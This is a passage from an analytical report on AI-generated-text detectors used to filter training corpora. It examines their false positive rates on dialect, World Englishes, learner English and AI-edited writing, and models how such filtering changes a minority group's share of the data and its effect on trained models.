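Basu and colleagues write that they evaluated the detectors only on human-written texts, but the precision and recall they report don't fit this description. Recall is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels human, and precision is the share of texts labeled human that a person wrote. If every text in the test were human-written, precision would be 100% for every group, but Desklib's precision on Singlish is 44%.

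The figures make sense if the test mixed human and synthetic texts in equal numbers. Desklib labeled 26% of the human Singlish messages as human. According to the paper's appendix, it flagged 67% of the synthetic ones and so labeled the other 33% as human. In an equal mix, 26 of every 59 messages it labeled human would then be human, which matches the reported precision of 44%. The other dialect figures for Desklib and ZipPy also pass this check, as do all but one of those for E5-small. RADAR's figures fail it, because its precision on Singlish should be about 96% but is given as 18%, so its dialect results are best left out.

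On this reading, the false positive rate is whatever recall leaves over:

| Texts | Desklib: human flagged | Desklib: synthetic flagged | E5-small: human flagged | E5-small: synthetic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 74% | 67% | 65% | 9% |
| African American English | 80% | 66% | 29% | 2% |
| Standard American English | 65% | 88% | 3% | under 1% |

Desklib and E5-small both flagged human-written dialect more often than human-written standard English. E5-small's gap was 26 percentage points for African American English and 62 for Singlish. But both detectors were useless on these texts, because they flagged a larger share of the human texts than of the synthetic ones in five of the six comparisons, all except Desklib on standard English. ZipPy looks fair only because it flagged almost nothing, human or synthetic. It flagged at most 2% of the human texts in any of the three groups.

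A developer who tested these detectors on tweets would reject them, but one who tested them only on essays might not. Desklib separated pupils' essays from synthetic ones almost perfectly in the study by Stowe and colleagues, and a developer who saw only that result would not know that it misclassifies four in five dialect tweets.

The texts are very short. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) uses a sample of about 111,000 tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection that BAID also draws on. After cleaning, the tweets average 41 characters, or about eight words. Turnitin's minimum is 300 words. A web filter usually scores a whole page at once, so errors on eight-word messages are weak evidence of how it would perform on blog posts and forum threads.

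The three groups also differ in more than dialect. Text messages have their own abbreviations and spellings, which people in Ohio might use as much as people in Singapore, and E5-small may have reacted to those. Another part of the benchmark suggests that informality matters a great deal. Basu and colleagues classed young people's online slang under formality, not dialect. On messages in that slang, the false positive rate was 88% for Desklib and 96% for E5-small, higher than for either dialect.

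### School essays

BAID also includes persuasive essays by US pupils and records each writer's race. These essays allow a comparison by race within a single genre, and they give detectors more text to analyze. RADAR's figures are consistent for these essays, so the same calculation works for all four detectors.

| Detector | Essays by Black pupils flagged | Essays by White pupils flagged |
|---|---|---|
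| Desklib | 13% | 14% |
| RADAR | 34% | 35% |
| E5-small | 71% | 79% |
| ZipPy | 79% | 83% |

None of the four detectors flagged Black pupils' essays more often. *Is AI Text Detection Biased?* (Stowe, 2026), the larger study of 16 detectors, used some of the same essays and similarly found that race played only a minor role when considered on its own. Only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and pupil attribute showed an effect that was both statistically significant and of meaningful size, and the direction of those effects varied. Most of the detectors flagged essays by pupils from better-off families more often than essays by poorer pupils, but several did the opposite.

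Race is a poor guide to the dialect a pupil writes in. Many Black pupils do not speak African American English, and schools teach those who do to write in standard English. The essays are reasonable evidence that these detectors do not respond to other distinguishing features of Black pupils' school writing, but they cannot establish whether the detectors flag writing in African American English more often.

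One group in the benchmark, American Indian and Alaskan Native pupils, did fare much worse. Desklib flagged 35% of their essays, against 14% for White pupils, and the other three detectors also flagged their essays somewhat more often. The group has only 184 texts, which may come from a few schools or essay questions. The gap could therefore have causes unrelated to the pupils' English, but it is worth testing on a larger sample.

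### Dialect as a sign of a human writer

In principle, a detector could treat dialect forms that people use and language models rarely use as evidence of a human writer. Models are bad at African American English even when asked for it. Dunlap and McCoy had three models write narratives in the voice of African American interviewees, then counted grammatical features in these narratives and in transcripts of 272 real interviews. The figures below are occurrences per 10,000 sentences.

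| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much") | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

All three models underused habitual "be" and negative concord, so a detector could reasonably treat both as evidence of human writing. "Ain't" is less reliable, because the real speakers used it about 120 times as often as GPT-4o-mini, but Gemma used it three times as often as the speakers. A classifier could learn to treat "ain't" as a sign of human writing if its synthetic examples were GPT-4o-mini's imitations of the dialect, or as a sign of machine writing if they were Gemma's. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may imitate the dialect better or exaggerate other features.

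The result also casts doubt on the synthetic half of BAID's dialect data, which came from models instructed to imitate each variety. If those imitations are as inaccurate as those Dunlap and McCoy measured, BAID's detection rates measure how well a detector catches caricatures of a dialect, and most synthetic text on the web doesn't imitate a dialect.

Human readers seem to use this kind of evidence. In an experiment in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), people tried to tell human from synthetic tweets in four Arabic dialects. They relied partly on the language models' use of standard Arabic. In Arabic texts more generally, they noticed that people occasionally use an English term, while the models write only in Arabic. The readers still found synthetic tweets harder to identify than human ones, so these clues were far from sufficient. The experiment did not involve detectors,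 but it shows that dialect and mixed language can help indicate whether a person or a model wrote a text.

### World Englishes and mixed languages

World Englishes are the varieties that developed in countries such as India, Nigeria, Singapore and the Philippines, where English is often an official language. Their speakers fall between the two groups that researchers usually study. Many learned English after another language but use it every day, in a form with its own settled conventions. If a detector was trained on American prose, expressions that are standard in Manila or Lagos may be rare in its training data.

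Few tests of detectors cover these varieties. BAID's Singlish messages are the largest sample discussed here, but they have all the problems described above. Bendo (2026), in *False Positives in AI Writing Detection*, ran ZeroGPT and Copyleaks on ten essays by Filipino undergraduates, and describes the work as small-scale and exploratory. Ten essays can show that a detector makes mistakes but can hardly rule them out. Even if a detector flagged none of the ten, its false positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Many of the Asian essays that Li and Wan used come from places where English is an established second language, but their study gives no usable false positive rate for those essays.

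Code-switching, the mixing of two languages in one text, has been studied even less. In Smirnov's test on Hinglish, the only one discussed here, the detector flagged nearly half the texts at the default threshold and none at a much stricter one. A web filter that has to catch text from unfamiliar models cannot use a threshold that strict, and the two published figures do not show how much Hinglish it would flag at the threshold it would need.

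Smirnov also trained a detector on Chinese. At the default threshold, it flagged 14.5% of human-written Wikipedia text but only 1.8% of informal answers. This supports the view that polished prose is at risk of being flagged in more than one language. However, informal Chinese is not a regional dialect, and a detector that rarely flags informal writing could still wrongly flag dialect.

### What a sound test would need

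This research establishes that some open detectors very often make errors on short, informal writing, including writing in dialect, and that the choice of detector can change which community loses more text. Dialect itself could plausibly cause errors or protect writers from them. Finding out which would take a different kind of study, one that separates dialect from the topics, platforms and text lengths that come with it.

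The best design would compare the same content by the same author in two varieties, much as Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after editing. Speakers of both varieties could write about the same subject twice, under supervision to keep chatbots out. Half would start with the dialect version and half with the standard one, since writing a second draft may itself change the text. Existing collections are a weak substitute. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers on detection and found none that held a text's origin fixed to isolate how writing conditions affect the scores. Kirichenko also notes that even the direction of a difference in vocabulary between people and machines can change depending on which people are chosen.

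The texts should also be the kinds and lengths that a filter would score. For a web corpus, that means blog posts, reviews and forum threads of several hundred words. A few dozen human texts written before 2019 in each genre would help check that the commissioned writing is typical.

Speakers of the dialect should label the texts. The tweets in TwitterAAE come from users whose vocabulary made them likely speakers of African American English. When native speakers checked the classifier's picks for Deas and colleagues, they recognized the dialect in fewer than half. Mislabeling on that scale can hide a real bias. Suppose a detector flags 20% of dialect texts and 5% of standard ones. If half the texts in the dialect group are really standard English, the measured rate for the group is 12.5%, and the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

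A test also needs synthetic texts, because a false positive rate means little without the detection rate at the same threshold, as ZipPy's results show. The synthetic texts should come from several recent models, and most should be in standard English, like most of what a filter has to remove. The test should use the developer's intended threshold for both varieties.

Finally, the sample has to be large enough to detect differences between the low error rates of today's good detectors. A study that compared separate sets of texts would need about 770 texts in each variety to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% in standard English to 3% in dialect. A gap of that size would not show up in the Reddit audit, where the margins of error are 2 to 4 points.

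## Should writing corrected with AI count as human?

Many non-native writers draft their own text and then ask a language model to correct it, so even a detector that never flagged unedited human writing could remove much of what they publish. Suppose an engineer in Vietnam writes in English about why a flood barrier failed, and a chatbot rewords her sentences. A detector that flags the result may be right, since a model chose many of the words, but a filter that removes all flagged text would also remove her observations and explanation.

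AI-edited text is common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, which found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask the model to change text they supply, for example by editing or translating it.

### Who uses AI to edit

The best evidence on who corrects their writing with AI comes from science, where the motive is strong. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes a study in which the same abstracts got higher ratings for scientific quality when written in more native-like English. Many researchers cannot afford a professional editor.

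*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates AI use from word counts. It starts from 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common in abstracts in 2024. It then uses the trend between 2018 and 2022 to project how many later papers would contain such words if nobody used a model. If *p* is the projected share and *q* the actual one, then at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the papers involved a model. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a projected 33%, so the minimum is .17/.67, or about 25%. Larger sets of words give higher minimums, and the paper's estimate is the highest reliable one.

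In 2025, an estimated 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers included text that a model had edited or drafted, compared with 37% of papers from countries where most people are. The share ranged from 28% for the UK to 85% for South Korea.

The true gap may be smaller, because the method assumes that almost every paper written with a model's help contains at least one of the chosen words. The published figures imply that about 94% of papers from the English-speaking countries would have contained one even without a model's help, which leaves little room for an increase. If 2% of model-assisted papers contained none of the words, the estimates would become roughly 81% and 54%. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) adds that an author's country does not reveal their first language, and that native speakers may be better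 at removing a model's telltale wording.

Other measurements also find a smaller gap. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, that share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. The 2021 figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly error, so the rises of 15.5 and 11.4 points are a better guide to AI use than the 2024 shares. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more AI use in biology preprints from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and the UK, but similar levels across regions in computer science.

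Surveys can separate editing from drafting, which word counts can't. The largest survey that Holzwarth and colleagues list covered 5,229 researchers in spring 2024. In it, 28% said they had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. These figures are self-reported and combine native and non-native writers. Xu (2025) read the 168 declarations of AI use in 8,859 articles. The most common purposes were to improve readability (51%) and to check grammar (22%).

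A filter could not rely on declarations of AI use to identify edited text. Researchers at Peking University found them in only 76 of more than 75,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026).

Scientists who are not native English speakers probably use AI more than native speakers do, at least in biomedicine, and researchers report editing with it far more often than drafting. It is unknown whether the same holds for people who write blogs or product reviews in a second language, since they have less reason to polish their English.

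### The same abstracts before and after editing

In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (*PeerJ Computer Science*, 2025), Pratama tested how detectors score human writing edited with AI. The sample was 72 abstracts published in nine journals before ChatGPT's release. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half by authors in countries where English is neither official nor widely spoken. ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each wrote a new abstract from every title and, in a separate session, edited every original for clarity and readability. Pratama then ran all the versions through three free online detectors: GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a service called DetectGPT.

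| Detector | Originals not classed as human: native | Originals not classed as human: non-native | Edited versions rated 100% AI: native | Edited versions rated 100% AI: non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 11% | 25% |
| ZeroGPT | 19% | 14% | 1% | 3% |
| DetectGPT | 28% | 36% | 33% | 35% |

GPTZero was the only accurate detector of the three. It made no mistakes on the original abstracts and missed 4 of the 144 fully synthetic ones, while the other two missed about half. But it was also the only one whose scores differed between native and non-native authors after a model had edited their work. On a scale from 0 to 100, edited abstracts averaged 31 for native authors and 45 for non-native authors.

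The statistical evidence for that difference is weak. Its *p*-value of .036 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three detectors, and the test treated the two edited versions of each abstract as unrelated. The choice of editing model made a much larger difference. GPTZero's average score was 20 for the versions edited by ChatGPT and 56 for those edited by Gemini.

Pratama interprets the difference as bias against non-native authors, but the models may have changed more of those authors' sentences, which would make the higher scores accurate. The study doesn't report how much of each abstract the models rewrote, so it can't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, even a corpus filter that deleted only texts GPTZero rated 100% AI would remove a quarter of the non-native authors' edited abstracts and a ninth of the native authors'.

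### Light and heavy edits

Many detectors cannot tell a proofread text from a rewritten one. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran twelve detectors on the results. GLTR flagged 7% of the originals, but 41% after they asked GPT-4o for "extremely minor" changes. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts whether the models were told to change 1% of the words or 75%. Correction can also raise or lower a score. It raised learners' scores in Smirnov's tests but got many of the TOEFL essays past the detectors of 2023.

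Thai and colleagues, three of the four of whom work at Pangram, built EditLens, a detector that estimates how much a model has changed a text. They had language models edit human texts, measured how much each edited version differed from its original, and trained the detector to predict that difference from the edited version alone. They inspected examples by hand to decide how small a change still leaves a text human. The training labels of any detector of this kind include a judgment about what counts as human writing.

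Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, ran a version of EditLens on 273,420 edited versions of human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts. They used two thresholds to divide its scores into three classes:

| Edited texts | Classed as human | Classed as edited | Classed as synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to fix spelling, grammar or punctuation | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
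| Request to paraphrase | 4.7% | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| Request for clarity or persuasiveness | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |
| Up to 20% of the text changed | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| 60% to 80% of the text changed | 1.4% | 59.9% | 38.6% |

A filter that deleted only the synthetic class would therefore keep almost everything that a model had only proofread, but it would lose more than a third of the texts edited for clarity. The grammar row probably overstates the effect of ordinary proofreading on a score, because every request also specified how much to change (30%, 50% or 70%). The results also depended on the editing model, with the detector classing 40% of the texts edited by Llama as synthetic, against 12% for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. None of the samples consisted specifically of learners' drafts, which may need more changes than a Wikipedia article.

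### What a filter should do with edited text

One position is to drop AI-edited text because its wording carries the model's style. Holzwarth and colleagues found that in 2022, 79% of papers from non-English-speaking countries contained at least one of a fixed set of marker words, compared with 92% from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the figures were 95% and 96%. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports larger shifts in vocabulary and grammar among authors in China and Japan than among those in English-speaking countries. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) argues that a model revising a non-native writer's text steers it toward American English. A new model trained on a lot of such text would learn that narrower style.

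Dropping AI-corrected text raises the share of unedited wording in the corpus, but it can't bring back the writer's own draft, which was usually never published. A filter that deletes every document with any sign of a model's help would also discard a lot of text that may be entirely the writers' own. By December 2025, 89% of the biomedical papers showed such signs somewhere, but only about 40% of random 255-word passages did.

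The case for keeping edited text is that a person supplied the facts and arguments, and rewording need not make them useless for training. Developers already train on rewritten web pages, including those in Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of degradation when models trained on rephrased text mixed with natural text, although the range of word sequences shrank. Textbook-style synthetic data, by contrast, often made models worse. The comparison with AI-edited text is limited because a developer who rephrases a web page still has the original to mix in, while usually only the edited version of an AI-edited page is available.

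Editing with AI can also change what a text says. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, with the students' own revisions. The models' changes in meaning were larger and mostly went in the same direction, while the students' were small and varied. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removed much of the first-person voice. When told to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed one student's claim that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons.

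The models in this experiment also received an expert's comments on each draft, and some of these concerned content, so following them could require changes beyond grammar. The comments can't explain all the changes, since the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the team left the comments out. A developer who keeps edited text should expect editing to alter most reported facts less than opinions, though the study did not include factual reports.

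A third approach scores passages, or the degree of editing, instead of giving the whole document one label. Scoring passages works when a person wrote one paragraph and a model wrote the next. Thai and colleagues point out that it fails when a model has paraphrased a person's paragraph, because every sentence then mixes human and AI writing.

The detector in *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) scores each word by estimating the probability that a model edited it and how large the change was, then multiplying the two. A text with light changes (an intensity of .2) to 80% of its words has the same overall score, .16, as one with heavy changes (.8) to 20% of them, but the word scores show where the heavy changes are. The detector ranks an edited word above an unedited one 88.5% of the time. On student essays, the average score stayed at .01 when the writers revised their own work, while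 AI-edited versions averaged .59. Grammarly's "Fix any mistakes" command barely changed the score.

A developer could use such scores to sample heavily edited texts less often, or could keep the edited words but not train the model to predict them. Either method would still let the model learn from lightly corrected writing. But the amount of editing partly reflects how much help the writer needed. A beginner who supplied every fact in an article but needed every sentence reworded could get nearly the same score as someone who asked a chatbot to write the whole article.

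How much these losses matter depends on what the developer wants from the text. Deleting heavily edited text removes little distinctive wording, since the editing has already replaced the learner's phrasing or regional English. But it can remove a lot of knowledge. If the engineer's account is the only description of that flood barrier, deleting it removes facts from the corpus that a model could probably still have learned from the reworded version. Much less is lost when many other pages contain the same information.

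Writing that expresses values is the hardest case. An AI-edited opinion piece shows what its writer believes only to the extent that the model left the argument unchanged, and a detector can measure how much was edited but not whether the conclusion changed. If a developer keeps such pieces, a model's leanings may be attributed in the corpus to the people who signed them. If the developer deletes them, the corpus will contain fewer opinions from people who needed help with their English, whose views may differ from those of people who wrote without help.

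## Whose writing would a filter remove, and would the model change?

A filter deletes some of a group's writing, but it also deletes synthetic text. The group can therefore lose documents and still end up with a larger share of the training data.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose language models wrote 400,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in a corpus. Members of a minority group, such as learners of English or speakers of a dialect, wrote 60,000 of the rest, or 6% of the corpus. A hard filter catches 90% of the synthetic text. In the middle column below, it also wrongly flags 1% of the majority's documents and 10% of the group's. The last column instead uses the rates that Liang and colleagues found for eighth-graders and TOEFL candidates.

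| Documents | Before | After, with rates of 1% and 10% | After, with rates of 5.19% and 61.22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Majority | 540,000 | 534,600 | 511,974 |
| Minority group | 60,000 | 54,000 | 23,268 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 628,600 | 575,242 |
| Group's share | 6.0% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

With the milder rates, the filter is ten times as likely to delete a document by the group as one by the majority. The group's share of the human-written documents falls from 10% to 9.2%, but its share of all documents rises by almost half because the filter also removes 360,000 synthetic documents. With the TOEFL rates, the group's share of all documents falls despite that removal.

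The general rule is

share after = share before × (fraction of the group's writing kept) / (fraction of the whole corpus kept)

The group's share rises only if the filter keeps a larger fraction of the group's writing than of the whole corpus. In the middle column, it keeps 90% of the group's writing and 62.9% of the corpus, so the group's share rises. In the last column, it keeps 38.8% and 57.5%, so the share falls. The number of documents by the group falls in both cases, as it does whenever the false positive rate is above zero.

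Whether the group's share or its number of documents matters more depends on how the developer trains the model. Suppose the developer draws 500,000 documents at random from the corpus. The milder filter would raise the number written by the group from about 30,000 to 43,000, so the model would train on more of the group's writing. If the developer instead trains once on every document, the filter would reduce the number of the group's documents from 60,000 to 54,000.

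### How much synthetic text there is to remove

The filter helps the group only by removing synthetic text, so its effect depends on how much synthetic text there is. In the next table, the group always writes a tenth of the human text, and the filter has the milder error rates. The group's share would fall if its false positive rate were higher than the value in the last column.

| Synthetic share of the corpus | Group's share before | Group's share after | Break-even false positive rate |
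|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| 33% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 32.5% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 38.9% |

When synthetic text makes up 5% of the corpus, the filter that raised the group's share in the first example lowers it, because it deletes 10% of the group's writing and only 5.9% of everything else. The rows for 10% and 33% match the low and high estimates for English web pages. At the low estimate, the filter leaves the group's share almost unchanged. With the TOEFL rates, the share would fall unless synthetic text made up at least about 64% of the corpus.

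At the setting a web filter would need, Smirnov's rates for learners' essays fall on both sides of these limits. If a filter deleted only 1% of everyone else's writing, a 13% rate for learners would shrink their share at the low estimate and enlarge it at the high one, while a 46% rate would shrink it at both. But the detector with the 46% rate flagged even more of the native speakers' formal essays. A filter that deleted so much of everyone's writing could leave the learners' share intact.

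### Filtering more than once

Few corpora are filtered only once. Some that Deas and colleagues examined include C4, which had already been through its own filters, and the combined text was then filtered again.

Running the same detector twice at the same threshold removes nothing more, because every remaining text has already passed. Further wrongful removals happen only when a later filter flags human writing that the earlier ones passed. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10% of a group's documents, 90% of the documents remain when all five flag the same ones, and about 59% (0.9⁵) remain when their errors are independent.

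Ordinary web filters reject many of the same pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports how much of a Common Crawl sample each of several filters kept. A test for English kept 28.2% of the text, a test for repetition 45.3%, and a test for common English words 50.4%. If the three tests were independent, only 6.4% of the text would pass them all. A pipeline that combined them with several more filters kept 13%, so their rejections must overlap.

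AI-text detectors' errors overlap too. In the TOEFL study, 18 essays were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors, while independent errors at the same average rate would have produced about three at most. But overlap gives little protection when each detector makes many errors, and at least one of the seven flagged nearly every essay.

Retraining a detector could also produce new errors. If its examples of human writing come from a corpus filtered by an older detector that often mistakes non-native or nonstandard English for AI text, they will include less of that English, and the new detector may be worse at recognizing it as human. This feedback is plausible but not established.

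### Detection rates in practice

The example assumed a detection rate of 90%. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text meant to be hard to detect. The team gave three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) five passages by one author and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words. With 99 authors, this produced 297 passages of each kind, most about 500 words long.

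| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: missed | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| Imitated style: missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated scientific writing: missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Human writing: flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |

The team counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate for imitated text to about 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. A 90% detection rate is therefore a fair estimate for good commercial detectors when the text imitates a particular writer, but too low when it comes from a plain prompt. Much of the synthetic text on the web is probably closer to plain-prompt text, since few people who fill websites with it would bother to supply five samples of an author's work. The test didn't include paraphrasing tools or manual editing, which might evade detectors more often.

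The detection rate affects the group's final share less than the false positive rate on the group's writing does. In the first example, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 75%, about what the detectors managed on imitated scientific prose, reduces that share from 8.6% to 7.8%. The detection rate would have to fall to 22% before the group ended up with a smaller share than it started with. An outdated detector could be that bad, as Binoculars is on text from the newest models. It would then remove too little synthetic text to offset its errors on the group's writing.

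Epoch AI's results for human writing can't fill in the minority group's row of the example, because its human writers were well-known bloggers, fiction authors and scientists with a large body of work from before 2022. Even so, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of their passages. Sixteen of these were fiction, a tenth of all the fiction passages. The 495 passages also came from only 99 people, so even if a detector consistently misjudged 3% of such authors, the sample could have included none of them. An equally good test on English learners or dialect speakers would be far more useful to someone filtering a web crawl.

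### Which pages filters already remove

A filter deletes documents that share some feature, but the arithmetic treats a group's documents as interchangeable. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied how this selection works in filters that developers already use. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used programs to extract each site's subject, its country, the owner's occupation, and whether the owner was a person or an organization. Then they ran ten filters on another page from each site. Some judge quality, often by similarity to a reference collection such as Wikipedia, and others test whether a page is in English.

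For most filters, the team simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. One language test was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although another program had classed every page in the collection as English. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people, products and places that caused the test to make errors. Nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group of business sites about product quality and equipment, which many filters scored low. But the language tests still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the team adjusted for topic and length.

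The quality filters behaved largely like filters for subject matter. One that used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good writing removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, compared with the 10% expected if removal were unrelated to occupation. The filters favored pages by individuals over pages by organizations, in most cases even when the topic was the same. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organizations' pages are professionally edited. So we can't guess a filter's effects on a group from how polished the group's writing is.

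None of the ten filters detects AI text, and a site's country doesn't reveal its owner's first language. The study is most useful here for its explanation of the losses. A filter can remove a community's pages because of their subject or layout, regardless of their English, and a detector could do the same.

It also suggests how a detector could make errors that the older filters do not. One of the ten older filters gives higher scores to predictable pages, meaning those with low perplexity under a simple model of Wikipedia, and some of its highest scores went to legal pages. A detector that looks for predictable text would probably flag those pages first. A developer who ran both would therefore lose predictable writing as well as unpredictable writing.

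Filters can change the kind of text that remains as well as the amount. When Deas and colleagues compared C4 with and without its block list, all 17 grammatical features of African American English that they tracked were rarer in the filtered version. The most frequent feature before filtering, leaving out a form of "to be" (as in "he running"), became much less prominent. But removing a document that looks like dialect doesn't always remove a native speaker's writing. Native speakers judged that 51% of the filtered texts in which they recognized features of African American English were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

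Human review could undo much of the damage done by block lists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that some training-data filters and chatbot safety filters flag sentences mentioning transgender people, women or Central Americans unusually often. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the training-data filters flagged. These sentences are about marginalized groups, though members of those groups may not have written them. Human review is much less promising for AI-text detectors, because a reader can see that a sentence is harmless but often can't tell who wrote it, and the expert readers in Stowe and colleagues' study did no better than chance.

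### Does less dialect text make a worse model?

No published experiment appears to have filtered a corpus with an AI-text detector and then tested the trained model on learner English or a dialect. Drayson and colleagues came closest to this design, but they trained and tested on Wikipedia articles. In the trial by Myakala and colleagues, the model lost facts once pruning went beyond the synthetic text, but the trial used only eight invented facts, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to a variety of English. The most relevant evidence comes from teams that deliberately varied the dialect text in training.

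The most informative of these studies concerns Québec French. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained finished language models further on 30 million tokens of Québec text. They then tested whether the models could pick the meaning of a regional expression from ten options. For CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, they repeated the training, each time leaving out one kind of text and adding more of the others to keep the total amount the same.

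| Further training of CroissantLLM | Score on regional expressions |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| All sources | 33.7 |
| Without Québec Wikipedia | 33.8 |
| Without news | 34.8 |
| Without forums and social media | 34.9 |
| Without literature | 28.3 |

Literature made up less than a fifth of the full collection, yet leaving it out erased nearly all the improvement. Leaving out twice as much forum and social media text did no harm. Doubling the training text from 30 to 60 million tokens, in an even mix of formal and informal sources, raised the score by only 0.1. Khan and colleagues suggest that the literary works helped because their vocabulary is older and denser.

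If this holds for other varieties, the number of documents a filter deletes is a poor measure of the damage. A detector that passes forum posts but flags polished regional prose could do more harm than one that makes many more errors on casual comments. Smirnov's detectors were roughly of the first kind, flagging formal essays far more often than Reddit answers. However, the test covers only expressions with a known definition, and old books may be more useful for learning those than for learning how people in Montréal talk now.

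A developer who judged the models by perplexity might also miss the damage, because the version without literature had the lowest (best) perplexity on new Québec text, 10.5 against 15.9 for the full collection. Training on informal Québec text alone lowered scores on regional expressions in eight of nine models and raised scores on standard French expressions in all nine.

Studies of other languages and varieties have found smaller or less consistent effects. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) trained Basque models from scratch, some on standard text only and some with social media posts and historical books added. This is closer to what a filter does, because it changes the original training data. On tasks with nonstandard Basque, the largest model averaged 73.8 with the extra text and 73.1 without it. The smaller models gained even less. In a test of reasoning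 about sentences in three Basque dialects, the largest model did slightly better without the nonstandard text, which the team attributes to the large amount of labeled data available for that task.

Leaving out all of this text lowered scores by less than one point on average, and a detector would remove only part of it. But these models classify and label text rather than write it. They were also trained further for each task, and the nonstandard text helped most where data for that training was scarce. An ordinary chatbot gets no special training on dialect tasks, so it may depend more on its corpus.

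Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three models further on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English. All three then scored 4 to 11 points lower on standard comprehension tasks rewritten in African American English. They also scored 6 to 12 points lower on the standard version, so the further training probably damaged their general abilities. Two models became better at recognizing sentiment in British, Indian and Australian English, and the third became worse. Adding a small amount of varied English to a finished model evidently does not reliably improve it, but these results are little evidence of what happens when a developer removes such text before training begins.

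All these tests could miss a change in how a model writes. In the same study, Painter and colleagues argue that current models can understand many varieties of English but answer in standard American English. They found that later stages of training changed how a model wrote but hardly changed its test scores. A filter could likewise weaken a model's ability to write in a dialect without lowering its score on any test of comprehension.

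### How the size of the loss might matter

Models do seem to do worse on a variety of a language when their training data contains none of it. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) reports that none of eight French models, most of them trained with no Québec text, was among the best at Québec expressions. Four did worse than random guessing on at least one test. The models differ in other ways too, so the missing text may not be the whole cause. Even a filter with a 61% false positive rate would leave some of a group's writing in the training data.

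*DialectLLM* (2026) offers a rough way to estimate the effect of losing part of the data. It trained a model on generated dialogues in dialect and tested how accurately the model completed responses. Accuracy was 47% with 1.2% of the training pool and 93% with 10% of it, an average gain of about 15 percentage points each time the data doubled. At that rate, losing 10% of the data would lower accuracy by about 2 points, and losing 61% would lower it by about 20. A corpus is unlikely to follow this pattern closely, because the training examples were task-specific and the test came from the same generator. But the calculation suggests why the effect of a 10% false positive rate on a model might be hard to notice, while the effect of a 61% rate would not be.

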